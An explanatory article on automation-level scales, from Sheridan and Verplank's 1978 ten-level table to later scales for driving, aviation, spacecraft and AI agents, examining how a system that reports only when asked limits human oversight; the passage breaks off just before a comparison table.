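# Levels of automation and human oversight of systems that report only when asked

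## The ten-level scale and the place of "informs only if asked"

A level of automation is a rank that describes how a person and a computer divide the deciding, acting and reporting in a task. The best-known ranking has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remote control for undersea vehicles. Writers on aircraft, robots and AI have since adopted it. Near the top of the scale, the computer carries out a task by itself and informs the human "only if asked". A person is usually still responsible for the results, which raises the question of what that person can oversee if the computer reports nothing unless asked.

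Later authors usually quote the scale in the shortened wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The table paraphrases that wording and runs from the least automation to the most.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
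| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts automatically, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human |

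On-request reporting, in which the computer acts and tells the person only if asked, is level 8 on the scale. At level 9 the computer decides whether to tell the person, so asking no longer guarantees an answer. At level 10 the computer ignores the human altogether. An older wording of level 8, from 1992, is clearer about timing. As reprinted in Inagaki (2003), *Adaptive Automation*, it has the computer inform the person "after execution only if he asks", so the person can learn only about something that has already happened.

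People nonetheless call level 8 "the highest level", understandably, because the computer already does the whole task there, leaving no further work to hand over at levels 9 and 10. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, come close to this usage when they call levels 7 to 10 together "the highest levels" and label all four "high agent autonomy". The label is a fair summary of who does the work, but it is too coarse for oversight because it covers both a computer that reports every action and a computer that nobody can question.

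### Levels 5 to 9 in one everyday task

Software updates on a laptop show how little may separate neighbouring levels. At level 5, approval, the laptop offers an update and installs it only if the owner agrees, so the old software stays in place while the owner is away on holiday. At level 6, the laptop announces that it will install the update and restart in ten minutes unless the owner cancels. An owner who is out of the room for those ten minutes misses the veto window.

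At level 7, automatic reporting, the laptop installs the update overnight and always shows a notice in the morning. At level 8, it installs the update without showing a notice, but an owner who wonders why the printer has stopped working can find the entry in the update history. At level 9, discretionary reporting, the laptop shows a notice only for changes that its own rules class as important, and the owner may not be able to find a record of the others.

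The same software is installed at levels 7, 8 and 9, and only the owner's knowledge of it differs. At level 8, the owner learns about it only if they have some reason to look.

Many ordinary devices give information on request. Inagaki mentions the notebook computer that displays its predicted battery life when the user rests the cursor on the battery icon. The icon gives only a forecast, but a person who never asks a level 8 system will not learn from it what it has already done.

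The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) applies the scale to systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. A system that recommends a manoeuvre, which the pilot may ignore, is at level 4. A system that takes control when the pilot fails to act could be anywhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on whether it gives the pilot time to act and when it informs the pilot. Level 5 is a doubtful fit, because a system at that level acts only with approval. Many aids in use rank lower. Inagaki puts the airliner system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision at level 4, because pilots may disregard its advice when they are sure it is wrong. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, placed the decision aids then being introduced for air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5.

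A level applies to a task, and often to one part of a task, more than to a machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that the title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". After 1978, Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level. For example, a laptop can install updates at level 8 but wait for approval before it buys anything.

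### Automation, autonomy and oversight

Hornbæk and colleagues adopt a definition of automation as a device or system that does all or part of something a human operator used to do or conceivably could do. According to a National Academies chapter on air traffic control, some writers apply the word to any added technology, while others reserve it for expert systems that make some decisions themselves.

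Johnson and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine works without outside help, as a Roomba does when it vacuums a room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and a Mars rover tightly controlled by NASA engineers has little of it. They apply both senses to a variant of level 6 in which the computer selects an action, warns the human in plenty of time to stop it, and afterwards reports only if asked. This machine is fully autonomous in the first sense, because it can do all of the work, but has no autonomy in the second, because the work remains subject to the human's direction and initiative. Its rank of six out of ten, which suggests a half-autonomous machine, therefore matches neither sense.

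That variant also shows that reporting on request can be combined with a veto. The ten-level list places "only if asked" at level 8, but a designer can pair it with stronger or weaker forms of control.

Sheridan and Verplank had supervisory control in mind, in which a person sets goals for a computer, watches it carry them out and steps in when needed. Johnson and colleagues infer from the 1978 table that the human starts the activity and has an implied obligation to monitor it. The human still has that obligation at level 8, but the computer provides information to help meet it only if asked.

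Human oversight is a person's ability to know what a system is doing or has done and to stop, correct or redirect it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it similarly as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Both definitions include knowledge of the system and the power to act on it. The wording of level 8 covers only the knowledge. It doesn't specify whether the person can halt the system, undo what it did or change what it will do next, so two level 8 systems may differ completely on those points. A silent software update that the owner can roll back leaves much more room for oversight than a silent payment that nobody can recover.

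Researchers who study human operators call the knowledge that oversight needs "situation awareness", meaning a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley writes that operators who have lost it typically ask what the automation is doing and why it did what it did. Endsley also describes an "automation conundrum". As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over by hand. On-request reporting makes this problem circular, because a person needs some situation awareness to see that there is anything to ask about, and at level 8 asking is a main way to gain it.

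Complacency means checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants. Seldom checking a system may be sensible if it almost never fails, but would be complacent if the system were less reliable. According to *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), complacency is among the problems of older automation that reappear with intelligent systems. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related decline in attention among users of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with software tools. These users face repeated requests for permission and in time stop looking closely at what they approve. An approval requirement can therefore also leave a person poorly informed, even though it is three levels below on-request reporting on the scale.

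### In, on and out of the loop

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe the same division of labour from the person's side. Some writers use them for varying degrees of human involvement and control, as *Beyond Levels of Automation* does. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that "in" and "on" differ in kind, and they define the boundary by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

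On the ten-level scale, the effect of a person's silence changes between level 5 and level 6. If a laptop's owner does nothing about a proposed update, the laptop doesn't install it at level 5 but does at level 6. Gao and colleagues put both levels in a single band, "partial agent autonomy", which doesn't show this change.

Levels 1 to 5 put the person in the loop. Baum and Laux mark no other boundary on the scale, but their definitions can be extended to higher levels. At level 6 the person is on the loop in real time, because they can veto an action before it takes effect. At levels 7 and 8 the system acts first, but the person may still have what Baum and Laux call asynchronous correction, in which someone reads the daily log or conducts a weekly audit, then adjusts the system so that it behaves differently in future. A level 8 system allows this if it keeps a readable record and somebody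 reads it and has the authority to change the settings. Levels 6 to 8 are therefore on the loop, though at level 8 the person can mainly oversee the system's work over time. They can correct a single action only if they happen to ask while there is still time to reverse it.

Level 10 is out of the loop. Level 9 fits neither band well, because the person can respond only to what the computer reports. For any action it doesn't report, the person is as far out of the loop as at level 10.

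*Designing by Degree* (2026), by van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, draws the outer boundary in a similar place in its framework, which assigns a loop position to each level of an eight-level scale from NASA. At level 7 of that scale, the automation informs the human only if the mission context requires it, and the human can override a decision only after execution has begun. The framework still counts that human as on the loop. It reserves "out of the loop" for level 8, where the human can neither get status updates nor interact further with the automation. Level 8 therefore describes a much more closed system on NASA's scale than on the ten-level one.

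The TNO framework conflicts with Baum and Laux lower on the scale, at NASA's level 4. There the automation carries out its own proposal if the human does not choose within a set time. Van Tuijn and colleagues call that human "in the loop", but the time limit turns the gate into a switch by Baum and Laux's definition. One therefore learns little from a claim that a product keeps a human in the loop without also knowing what happens when the human does nothing.

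"Out of the loop" also has a psychological meaning. Researchers speak of an out-of-the-loop performance problem when operators shift from active work to passive monitoring, lose situation awareness and then struggle to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to people who supervise AI agents. Someone with a formal veto can still be out of the loop in this sense. Baum and Laux note that even a person in the loop, who must click "approve" for every decision, is not an overseer if they do so without real judgement. They use the term only for someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who is in a position to intervene.

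### Kinds of evidence

These definitions establish what a person at level 8 can do, but whether people ask, and whether the answers help them, are empirical questions. Analysis of the scales can show what each level assumes about reporting, but it cannot predict behaviour. Mathematical models show when a supervisor should ask, given the burden of asking and the harm from missing a fault, and the results are only as accurate as the assumed values for both. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, such as making a report appear automatically instead of on request, because the experimenters hold the rest of the task constant.

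Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing data on human performance are suitable for design decisions in complex work environments. Accident reports come from those environments, but they cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Records of people using AI agents can show how often users approve or interrupt an action, but the users' reasons must largely be inferred. Standards and laws are evidence of what regulators and engineers expect a system to tell its overseer, whether or not the overseer can use it.

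## How the levels were put together

The ten levels began as a description of undersea work. By the late 1970s divers were close to the greatest depths they could reach, and going deeper put their lives at serious risk. The alternative was a teleoperator, a vehicle with sensors, motors and often a mechanical arm that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank reviewed such vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory between March 1977 and June 1978. Most of their 188-page report covers equipment, programming languages, undersea tasks and the performance of human operators, while the table of levels takes up three pages.

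Remote control was difficult because cameras showed little in cloudy water, mechanical arms were slower and clumsier than hands, and the communication link added delay and noise. Vehicles without a cable were especially hard to steer. Verplank wrote in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* that uncrewed ones had so far only followed simple pre-programmed paths or headed for a target. The operator might have only sonar data or slow-scan video, in which still pictures arrive one after another. Verplank proposed laying a prediction of the vehicle's movement over these pictures. In simulations, this gave operators good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

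Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan and Verplank as admitting that robots able to do the whole job did not yet exist, and neither did the understanding needed to build them. Sheridan and Verplank favoured adding modest computer help to vehicles that a person still directed. They also expected better artificial intelligence to replace some human functions while increasing the demands on others, so that good interaction between people and computers would matter more over time.

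SUPERMAN, a manipulator system that T. L. Brooks was developing at the same laboratory, shows what they had in mind. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and stored a short program. The arm gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If it met resistance above a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and started again. When the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator. The computer worked alone only briefly and on a narrow job, and the operator could interrupt it by grabbing the controls or pressing a stop button.

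### Six functions and a set of arrows

The 1978 table covers one decision at a time, such as whether to turn the nut again, and has three columns. The first describes the interaction, the second lists what the human does, and the third lists what the computer does. Arrows between the human and computer columns show which function leads to which. For example, an arrow from "approve action" to "start action" means the computer starts the action when the human approves it.

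Sheridan and Verplank built the levels from six elementary functions:

- **Request options:** the human asks what could be done.
- **Get options:** the human or the computer assembles the possibilities.
- **Select action:** one of them picks a possibility.
- **Approve action:** the human consents to it.
- **Start action:** one of them sets it going.
- **Tell:** the computer reports what it did.

Johnson and colleagues classify getting options, selecting and starting as "task work" because these functions get the job done. They classify requesting, approving and telling as "teamwork" because these functions involve both parties.

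At level 5, the human requests options for dealing with the nut. The computer gets them, selects one, and starts only when the human approves. At level 6, the computer selects an action and announces it early enough for the human to stop it. If the human does nothing, the computer starts.

At level 7, the computer gets the options, selects one, starts it and then tells the human what it did. Level 8 is the same, except that the computer tells the human only if asked. At level 9, the computer decides whether to tell the human. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job at all.

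| Level | What makes the computer start | What makes the computer tell the human afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The human approves | Not specified |
| 6 | The human does not stop it in time | Not specified |
| 7 | It has selected an action | It always tells |
| 8 | It has selected an action | The human asks |
| 9 | It has selected an action | It decides to tell |
| 10 | It decides that the job should be done | It decides to tell |

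Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in their teamwork. The human has one more function at level 8 than at level 7, because the human has to ask for the report. This is odd, since the human's share should shrink at higher levels.

Johnson and colleagues redrew part of the table with solid arrows for hard constraints, which enable or prevent the next function, and dashed arrows for optional commands. The request to tell has a dashed arrow because the computer can finish the job without it. If an operator forgets to approve an action at level 5, the arm stays still and the operator will probably notice, whereas the work carries on as before if an operator forgets to ask at level 8.

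The word "tell" is also vague. In their analysis of the redrawn level, Johnson and colleagues note that the computer depends on the human to settle what to tell, when, to whom and how. The human depends on the computer for the status of the action, the state of the surroundings and an estimate of progress. When asked about the nut, one level 8 arm might reply only that the job is finished, while another might add that the nut needed nine turns and met unusual resistance. Both replies fit the definition, but only the second would lead an operator to inspect the bolt.

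The table has no "stop" function, even though level 6 is supposed to give the human enough time to stop the computer. Johnson and colleagues call this an apparent oversight and suggest that it comes from treating an activity as a sequence of separate steps. To stop an action in time, a person has to follow it while the computer is working, and a simple sequence can't show two things happening at once. SUPERMAN did have a stop button, so the laboratory had built the function but left it out of the vocabulary for the levels. Because that vocabulary has no "undo" either, the definition of level 8 covers neither stopping nor undoing an action.

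### Attaching the reporting clause to other levels

Johnson and colleagues altered level 6 when they redrew it, adding the tell functions and matching text from level 8 so that one example would contain all the basic elements. In their version, the human can request options, request a selection, approve the action and request a report. The computer gets the options, selects, starts and tells. They argue that this does not significantly alter the original intention, because a footnote to the 1978 table indicated that other variations were possible.

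When the computer may act and when it must report afterwards are separate design choices. Reporting only when asked also fits level 5, where an operator could approve one turn of the nut and then learn how it went only by asking. A designer could also combine a veto window with a report after every action.

The upper half of the scale has three options for permission (approval, a veto window or none) and three for reporting (every time, on request or at the computer's discretion). Only three of the nine possible combinations have their own level. These are levels 7, 8 and 9, and in all three the computer needs no permission.

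The unnumbered combinations can differ greatly in what the human knows. On the altered level 6, the computer announces its plan before acting, so an operator who never asks knows the plan but not the outcome. At level 8, an operator who never asks may know neither. To place a system at level 8, an assessor would therefore have to check what the computer communicates before it acts, as well as whether it reports only if asked.

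### What the shorter versions lost

Few later readers have seen the three-page table. Sheridan published a version with one line per level in 1992, which Inagaki reprints, and Parasuraman and colleagues published a slightly different one in 2000. The wording of the upper levels changed across these versions.

| Level | 1978 | 1992 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it" | Allows "a restricted time to veto" | Same as 1992 |
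| 7 | Does the whole job and necessarily tells the human what it did | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs | Same as 1992 |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells what it did "only if human explicitly asks" | Informs "after execution only if he asks" | Informs "only if asked" |
| 9 | Does the whole job and tells what it did if it decides the human should be told | Informs after execution if it decides to | Informs only if it decides to |
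| 10 | Does the job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the human if it decides to | Decides everything and acts autonomously, "ignoring the human" | Same as 1992 |

The largest loss came when the 1978 table became a list, which dropped the human column and the arrows and described only the computer. The table showed that level 8 gives the human something to do, but in the list "only if asked" looks like a property of the machine.

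At level 8, the 1992 version dropped "what it did", so the wording no longer specified the content of the report. It also dropped "explicitly", which had ruled out a computer that guesses when a person would like to know. The 2000 version then removed "after execution", which had specified the timing of the report. Taken alone, its line for level 8 doesn't mention that the computer acts, and a reader has to get that from the line for level 7. A version for air traffic control on SKYbrary restores the action, with the computer choosing a method, executing it and informing the human only on request.

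The change at level 6 from "plenty of time" to "a restricted time" weakened the human's position. Whether a person has plenty of time depends on how long they need to understand the plan and react, so a designer could fail to provide it. The later wording sets no minimum, so ten seconds would satisfy it even if no operator could judge the plan that quickly.

Level 10 changed most between the 1978 scale and the shorter versions. On the 1978 scale, the level 10 computer decided whether to report to the human, as at level 9, but it also decided whether the job needed doing. A person might therefore be no worse informed at level 10 than at level 9. The idea that the computer ignores the human altogether comes from the shorter versions.

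The lower levels also changed. At level 1 in the 1978 list, the human made every decision and the computer only carried it out, which suits a remote arm that a computer drives anyway. At level 1 in the later lists, the computer offers no assistance. The computer first suggests a single option at level 3 in the 1978 list but at level 4 in the later ones, where it narrows the options to a few at level 3. An author who cites the 1978 report for "level 4" may therefore be describing a different arrangement from the one in that report. Levels 7 to 9 kept their order, so level 8 means reporting on request in every version.

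### Four stages, each with its own level

The 2000 paper shortened the list and set out the four functions that can each have their own level. These functions are successive stages of a task, and the ten-level list describes the stage at which someone chooses what to do. Inagaki illustrates the stages mainly with aircraft.

Information acquisition is the gathering of data, which can include filtering. If an engine catches fire during take-off, for example, the sensors may detect the fire immediately, but the warning system delays the bell until the aircraft has climbed to a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a certain time, such as 25 seconds, after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must decide whether to take off.

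Information analysis works out what the data mean. An enhanced ground proximity warning system, for instance, compares the aircraft's position with a terrain database and can colour the ground on the display red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft.

Decision selection covers the choice between possible actions, and Inagaki also places diagnosis here. An expert system that lists several possible faults, with its degree of belief in each, is at level 2 or 3. One that shows only the most likely fault is at level 4.

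Action implementation means carrying out the choice. A photocopier may sort and staple the pages itself or leave both jobs to the user.

None of the four stages covers reporting to the person. A designer could choose a degree of automation for each stage and still have to decide whether the computer reports what it did, because only the ten-level list contains a rule about that. The fire bell also shows that a person may be missing information long before a report is due. Pilots who have no sign of a fire have no reason to ask about one, even if the system would answer. The designers kept the bell silent deliberately, because passing on every piece of information at a critical moment can cause trouble.

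Parasuraman and colleagues applied the model to future air traffic control. They recommended high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, if the system proved reliable. For decisions, they recommended high levels only where the risk was low. For other decisions, the computer should at most suggest a preferred option (level 4). If designers still automated risky decisions more heavily, a person should help carry them out, as a last chance to catch an error.

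Suppose two aircraft are converging in crowded airspace. Under this recommendation, the computer could collect the radar data and flight plans without help, calculate that the aircraft will pass too close to each other, and suggest that one of them climb. The controller would decide whether to accept the suggestion. If a designer let the computer make that decision too, the controller should still have to send the instruction to the pilot, and could notice then that the climb leads towards a third aircraft.

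On-request reporting is level 8, four levels above the limit for a decision of this kind, so it would be out of place here. It could be acceptable for a routine, low-risk step, perhaps the transfer of an aircraft from one controller's sector to the next in quiet conditions. The model is less useful for deciding which steps count as low-risk. Its main criteria are the effects on the human, namely workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action are secondary. These criteria are sensible but qualitative, and two designers could apply all of them and still disagree about which steps are low-risk.

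Keeping a person involved in the action can also do harm. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground proximity alarm sounded, the pilots immediately began to climb but failed to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together. The pilots had already decided to climb, so this would have automated only part of carrying out their decision. The case supports setting separate levels of automation for separate stages, but it counts against a general rule that people should carry out every risky action.

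### Sheridan on how people used the scale

In a 2000 article quoted by Johnson and colleagues, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues attribute this to researchers stretching a table about one decisive step to cover all the activity of complex teams of people and machines.

Sheridan wrote in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics had complained that the scale gave no guidance on how to use it in design, and Sheridan answered that the original paper was never meant to provide any. Shneiderman (2020) instead describes computer autonomy as a central goal of the ten levels. The undersea work fits Sheridan's account better, since the 1978 proposal was to add modest help to vehicles that people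 controlled. Still, because the numbered list ends in full autonomy, it can easily give the impression that engineers should aim for the higher levels.

The 2000 paper complicates Sheridan's defence because Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered their model as design guidance, "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated". Sheridan later sounded much less confident. In a journal issue on levels of automation, which EE World covered in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he argued that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective" and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and repeated trial and error.

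Johnson and colleagues had reached a similar view of the 2000 model. They agreed that measures of human performance are useful for judging a design, but doubted that the levels add anything but labels to those measures. A designer who wants to know whether operators will ask a level 8 system the right questions still has to build it, try it and compare it with an alternative.

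## How later scales treat reporting to the human

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer does the same work at levels 7, 8 and 9, and only its reporting changes. Later scales differ on whether reporting affects a system's rank, so a system that reports only when asked may rank at the top of one scale, fall between two levels of another and have no fixed place on a third.

### Scales based on who does the work

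Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, proposed another ten-level scale for many kinds of physical and mental task. They based it on four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had already published the full table, which assigns each function to the human, the computer or both.

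The two researchers list the 1978 functions as "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". Their own scale includes generating, selecting and implementing, which correspond roughly to the first three. It adds monitoring but has no counterpart to approving or telling.

Monitoring means scanning displays to see what state the system is in. A human can do this, whereas telling the human was always the computer's job. At level 9, Supervisory Control, the human and the computer share the monitoring, and the computer does everything else. At level 10, Full Automation, the computer does all the monitoring too. The two highest levels therefore still differ in what the human knows, but this is because the human has to monitor the system at level 9, not because the computer has to report to them.

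On-request reporting could fall at either level. Suppose a computer runs part of an oil refinery overnight and lists the valves it has adjusted only when someone opens the right page. The system is at level 9 if an operator has the job of opening that page every hour, because the human then shares in the monitoring, and at level 10 if nobody has that job. This approach makes the human's duty explicit, which the shortened versions of the 1978 scale did not. Its drawback is that it can give the same rank to a computer that sounds a chime after every adjustment and one that reports only when asked.

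Kaber and Endsley designed their scale with manufacturing, remote operation, air traffic control and piloting in mind. Operators in these fields often have live displays, so they may not need a separate report. But Kaber and Endsley thought humans were poorly suited to supervising and monitoring, and they designed the scale partly to find arrangements that would keep operators more involved.

The SAE J3016 standard differs more from the 1978 scale. It defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the levels differ in how restricted the driving environment is, who is responsible for the more advanced driving actions, and who takes over if something goes wrong. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains the fallback. At level 3 the car drives itself,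 with a human as the fallback. At level 4 the system is its own fallback, and at level 5 it can drive this way in any environment.

A level 3 car needs a way to call its driver back, and the standard's term for this message is a "request to intervene". The message is about what the driver must do next, not what the car has done. A level 4 car that brakes hard for a plastic bag could explain this to the passenger afterwards, record it for anyone who looks, or do neither, and it would still be level 4.

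On-request reporting therefore has no fixed place on the driving scale. This may not matter much to someone in the car, who can feel it brake, but it matters more to a company that runs a fleet of empty cars and knows only what they transmit or record.

### Scales with a silent top level

*A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) includes reporting in its five-level scale of automation, which is meant for decision makers who may have no technical training. The machine suggests options at level 1, acts with approval at level 2 and acts unless a human vetoes at level 3. At level 4 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 5, which differs from level 4 only in reporting, it acts without informing anyone.

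Simmler and Frischknecht took four of these levels from a scale that Endsley published in 1987. They added level 4, taking it from a 2006 work by Weyer. Without it, the scale would have gone straight from giving the human a limited time to veto an action to full automation. They introduced a new level where a change affected how people perceive the human's role and assign responsibility. They thought a human who knows about the machine's actions still has a role, even without doing anything.

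One of their examples is a medical program that can reach a diagnosis and order medication without human influence. The program is at level 4 if it notifies the physician of every order and at level 5 if it doesn't. A program that lists its orders in the patient's file, where the physician can look them up, is harder to place. It acts without informing anyone, so a literal reading puts it at level 5. But a program that keeps no list is also at level 5, and it leaves the physician much worse off.

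Their second scale, for technical autonomy, only partly makes up for this. It ranks machines by four properties, including whether an observer can trace how the system gets from input to output. A medical program with fixed, visible rules would be at level 1 for autonomy, while one that keeps learning and collects data from the internet would be at level 5. A physician who asked about an order could expect a better explanation from the simpler program. But the physician could know the rules for prescribing a drug without knowing that the program had prescribed it.

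Cihon and colleagues summarise level 4 of Simmler and Frischknecht's automation scale as "human off the loop". But a human at that level can still be on the loop by Baum and Laux's definitions.

NASA's scale gives more detail about what the human sees. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, developed it while designing SMART, a program to help manage the flight of a future crewed spacecraft. They thought the ten-level scale mixed who makes a decision (levels 2 to 4) with how the computer carries it out (levels 5 to 9). They therefore made separate eight-level scales for four kinds of function: observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting.

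These functions resemble the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, but Proud and colleagues specified the human's access to information for every function. The table paraphrases the top three levels.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Shows prioritised information | Shows all results | Shows a reduced set of ranked options, with reasons | Acts, informs the human and allows an override afterwards |
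| 7 | Shows only that the program is running | Shows results only if they fit a programmed context | Shows a reduced set of ranked options, without reasons | Acts, informs the human only if the context requires it, and allows an override afterwards |
| 8 | Shows no information | Shows no results | Shows no results | Acts and allows no interaction |

Proud and colleagues describe these upper levels as giving the human "decreasing access to information and decreasing override capability". None of these levels includes a computer that reports when asked. In the Act column, level 6 is automatic reporting and level 7 is close to discretionary reporting, because the program applies its own rules about when to inform the crew. On-request reporting would fall between these two levels.

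An assessor could round a system that reports only when asked up to level 7, but only if it has an override. A computer that answered questions but gave the crew no way to reverse its actions would fit neither level 6 nor level 7. It wouldn't fit level 8 either, because the crew can't interact with the computer at that level.

More recent work with the NASA scale suggests that designers may want the option it lacks, which is reporting only when asked. Van Tuijn and colleagues designed an interface for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats that combined several levels. The system filters and prioritises sensor data at level 6, but the operator can open the detailed data on demand to check what the sensors found. For routine manoeuvres, the system still informs the operator after acting. The design shows that on-demand information can be added to a NASA level, but only two naval experts evaluated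 it, so there is little evidence of how well the combination works.

### The British scale for pilots

Of the later scales, PACT, short for "pilot authorisation and control of tasks", comes closest to having on-request reporting at its top level. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) describes it as part of a British Ministry of Defence project on computer assistance for fast-jet pilots. Before a flight, the pilot agrees "contracts" that set a level for each task. Each of the scale's six levels specifies what information the pilot receives.

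| Level | What the computer does | What the pilot receives |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Automatic | Acts with full autonomy, though the pilot can interrupt | On/off status, failure warnings, and performance "only if required" |
| 4, Direct Support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Feedback on the action and warnings if it fails |
| 3, In Support | Gives advice and acts if the pilot authorises it | Advice beforehand, feedback afterwards and warnings if the action fails |
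| 2, Advisory | Gives advice | Advice beforehand |
| 1, At Call | Gives advice only if the pilot requests it | Advice beforehand, only on request |
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | No report, because the pilot does the task |

"Only if required" could mean that the pilot requires the information, in which case Automatic has on-request reporting. It could also mean that the situation requires it, which would put Automatic closer to level 9 of the ten-level scale, where the computer decides when to report. On either reading, the pilot gets failure warnings and can interrupt, neither of which is in the wording of level 8.

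At PACT's Automatic level, the computer warns the pilot of failures, so silence suggests that it has detected none. A pilot can't infer this at level 8 of the ten-level scale, where the computer reports only when asked. Even on PACT, the computer may not register a failure if it successfully carries out the wrong action.

A display from the project shows how the amount of reporting could change during a flight. The release of chaff, radar-reflecting material that an aircraft drops to confuse enemy radar, is set to Automatic by default. Under the contract, the level can fall to 4, 2 or 0 if, for example, less than 30% of the chaff remains. At level 4, the pilot would begin to receive feedback on each release and could revoke it. The computer also stores the conditions for such a change, so the pilot can look up the rules for reporting as well as the results.

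### Scales for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To compare the levels, they imagine asking the same agent at each one for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

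At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments on it. It contacts the user to get a password, for instance, or to confirm the format of the report. At level 5 the user is an observer, and the agent finds the literature, analyses the data and writes the report alone. The user can read its activity logs and stop it with an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise give it input or change its course.

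A log that the user has to open is a form of on-request reporting, so the observer level (level 5) looks much like level 8 of the ten-level scale with an off-switch added. However, Feng and colleagues list the off-switch as the only control a level 5 agent must have, and they include the log only as an example characteristic. An agent with an off-switch and no log could still be at level 5.

The user of such an agent would have little basis for deciding when to use the off switch. Feng and colleagues leave open which monitoring tools a level 5 agent should provide, but they describe effective ones as critical for detecting when the user should shut it off.

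On-request reporting can also occur at level 4. In the example for that level, the approver's agent asks for passwords to scholarly databases and otherwise ignores articles it can't open. The user might learn about the missing articles only by checking the sources. The agent skips each article without asking permission or reporting it, even though it asks for approval elsewhere. A single level for the whole agent doesn't show this difference.

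Feng and colleagues propose a test for assigning the levels. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without a user's help, and if its results reach a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. If not, they repeat the tasks with more and more user involvement until it succeeds. The test would measure how much help an agent needs but not what it reports, so an agent with a complete log and an agent with none could both be placed at level 5. Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, but a level 5 certificate would not show whether the agent keeps a log.

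Cihon and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring reporting separately. They scored software built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, on five attributes. Two concern the agent's impact: the actions it can take and the environment it can reach. The other three concern oversight: how the developers organise interactions between agents, whether the agent consults a human, and whether a user can see what the agent is doing (observability).

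Each attribute has three grades. For observability, dashboards or explanations for the user indicate the lowest autonomy, logs the middle grade, and no logs the highest. On-request reporting fits best in the middle grade, although a user may have to open a dashboard too. The more important difference is the intended reader. AutoGen's logs record the input, output, time and cost of each agent run, which may help a developer find a fault but mean little to the person using the product. A system may therefore be at level 8 for its developers while its users can't usefully ask it anything.

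Observability is scored separately from consulting a human, so the scores also show which agents combine independent action with limited reporting. Seven of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored never consult the user once they start. Four of those have dashboards or explanations. The other three, AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System and AutoTx, have only logs, which makes them the nearest of the ten to level 8.

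All of the applications had logs. Cihon and colleagues think this may be because the applications are open-source and intended for developers. They suggest closed products might provide logs to developers but not to users.

### Where on-request reporting would fall

The table compares the seven scales. Its last column applies to a system that does the whole task by itself and reports what it did only if asked.

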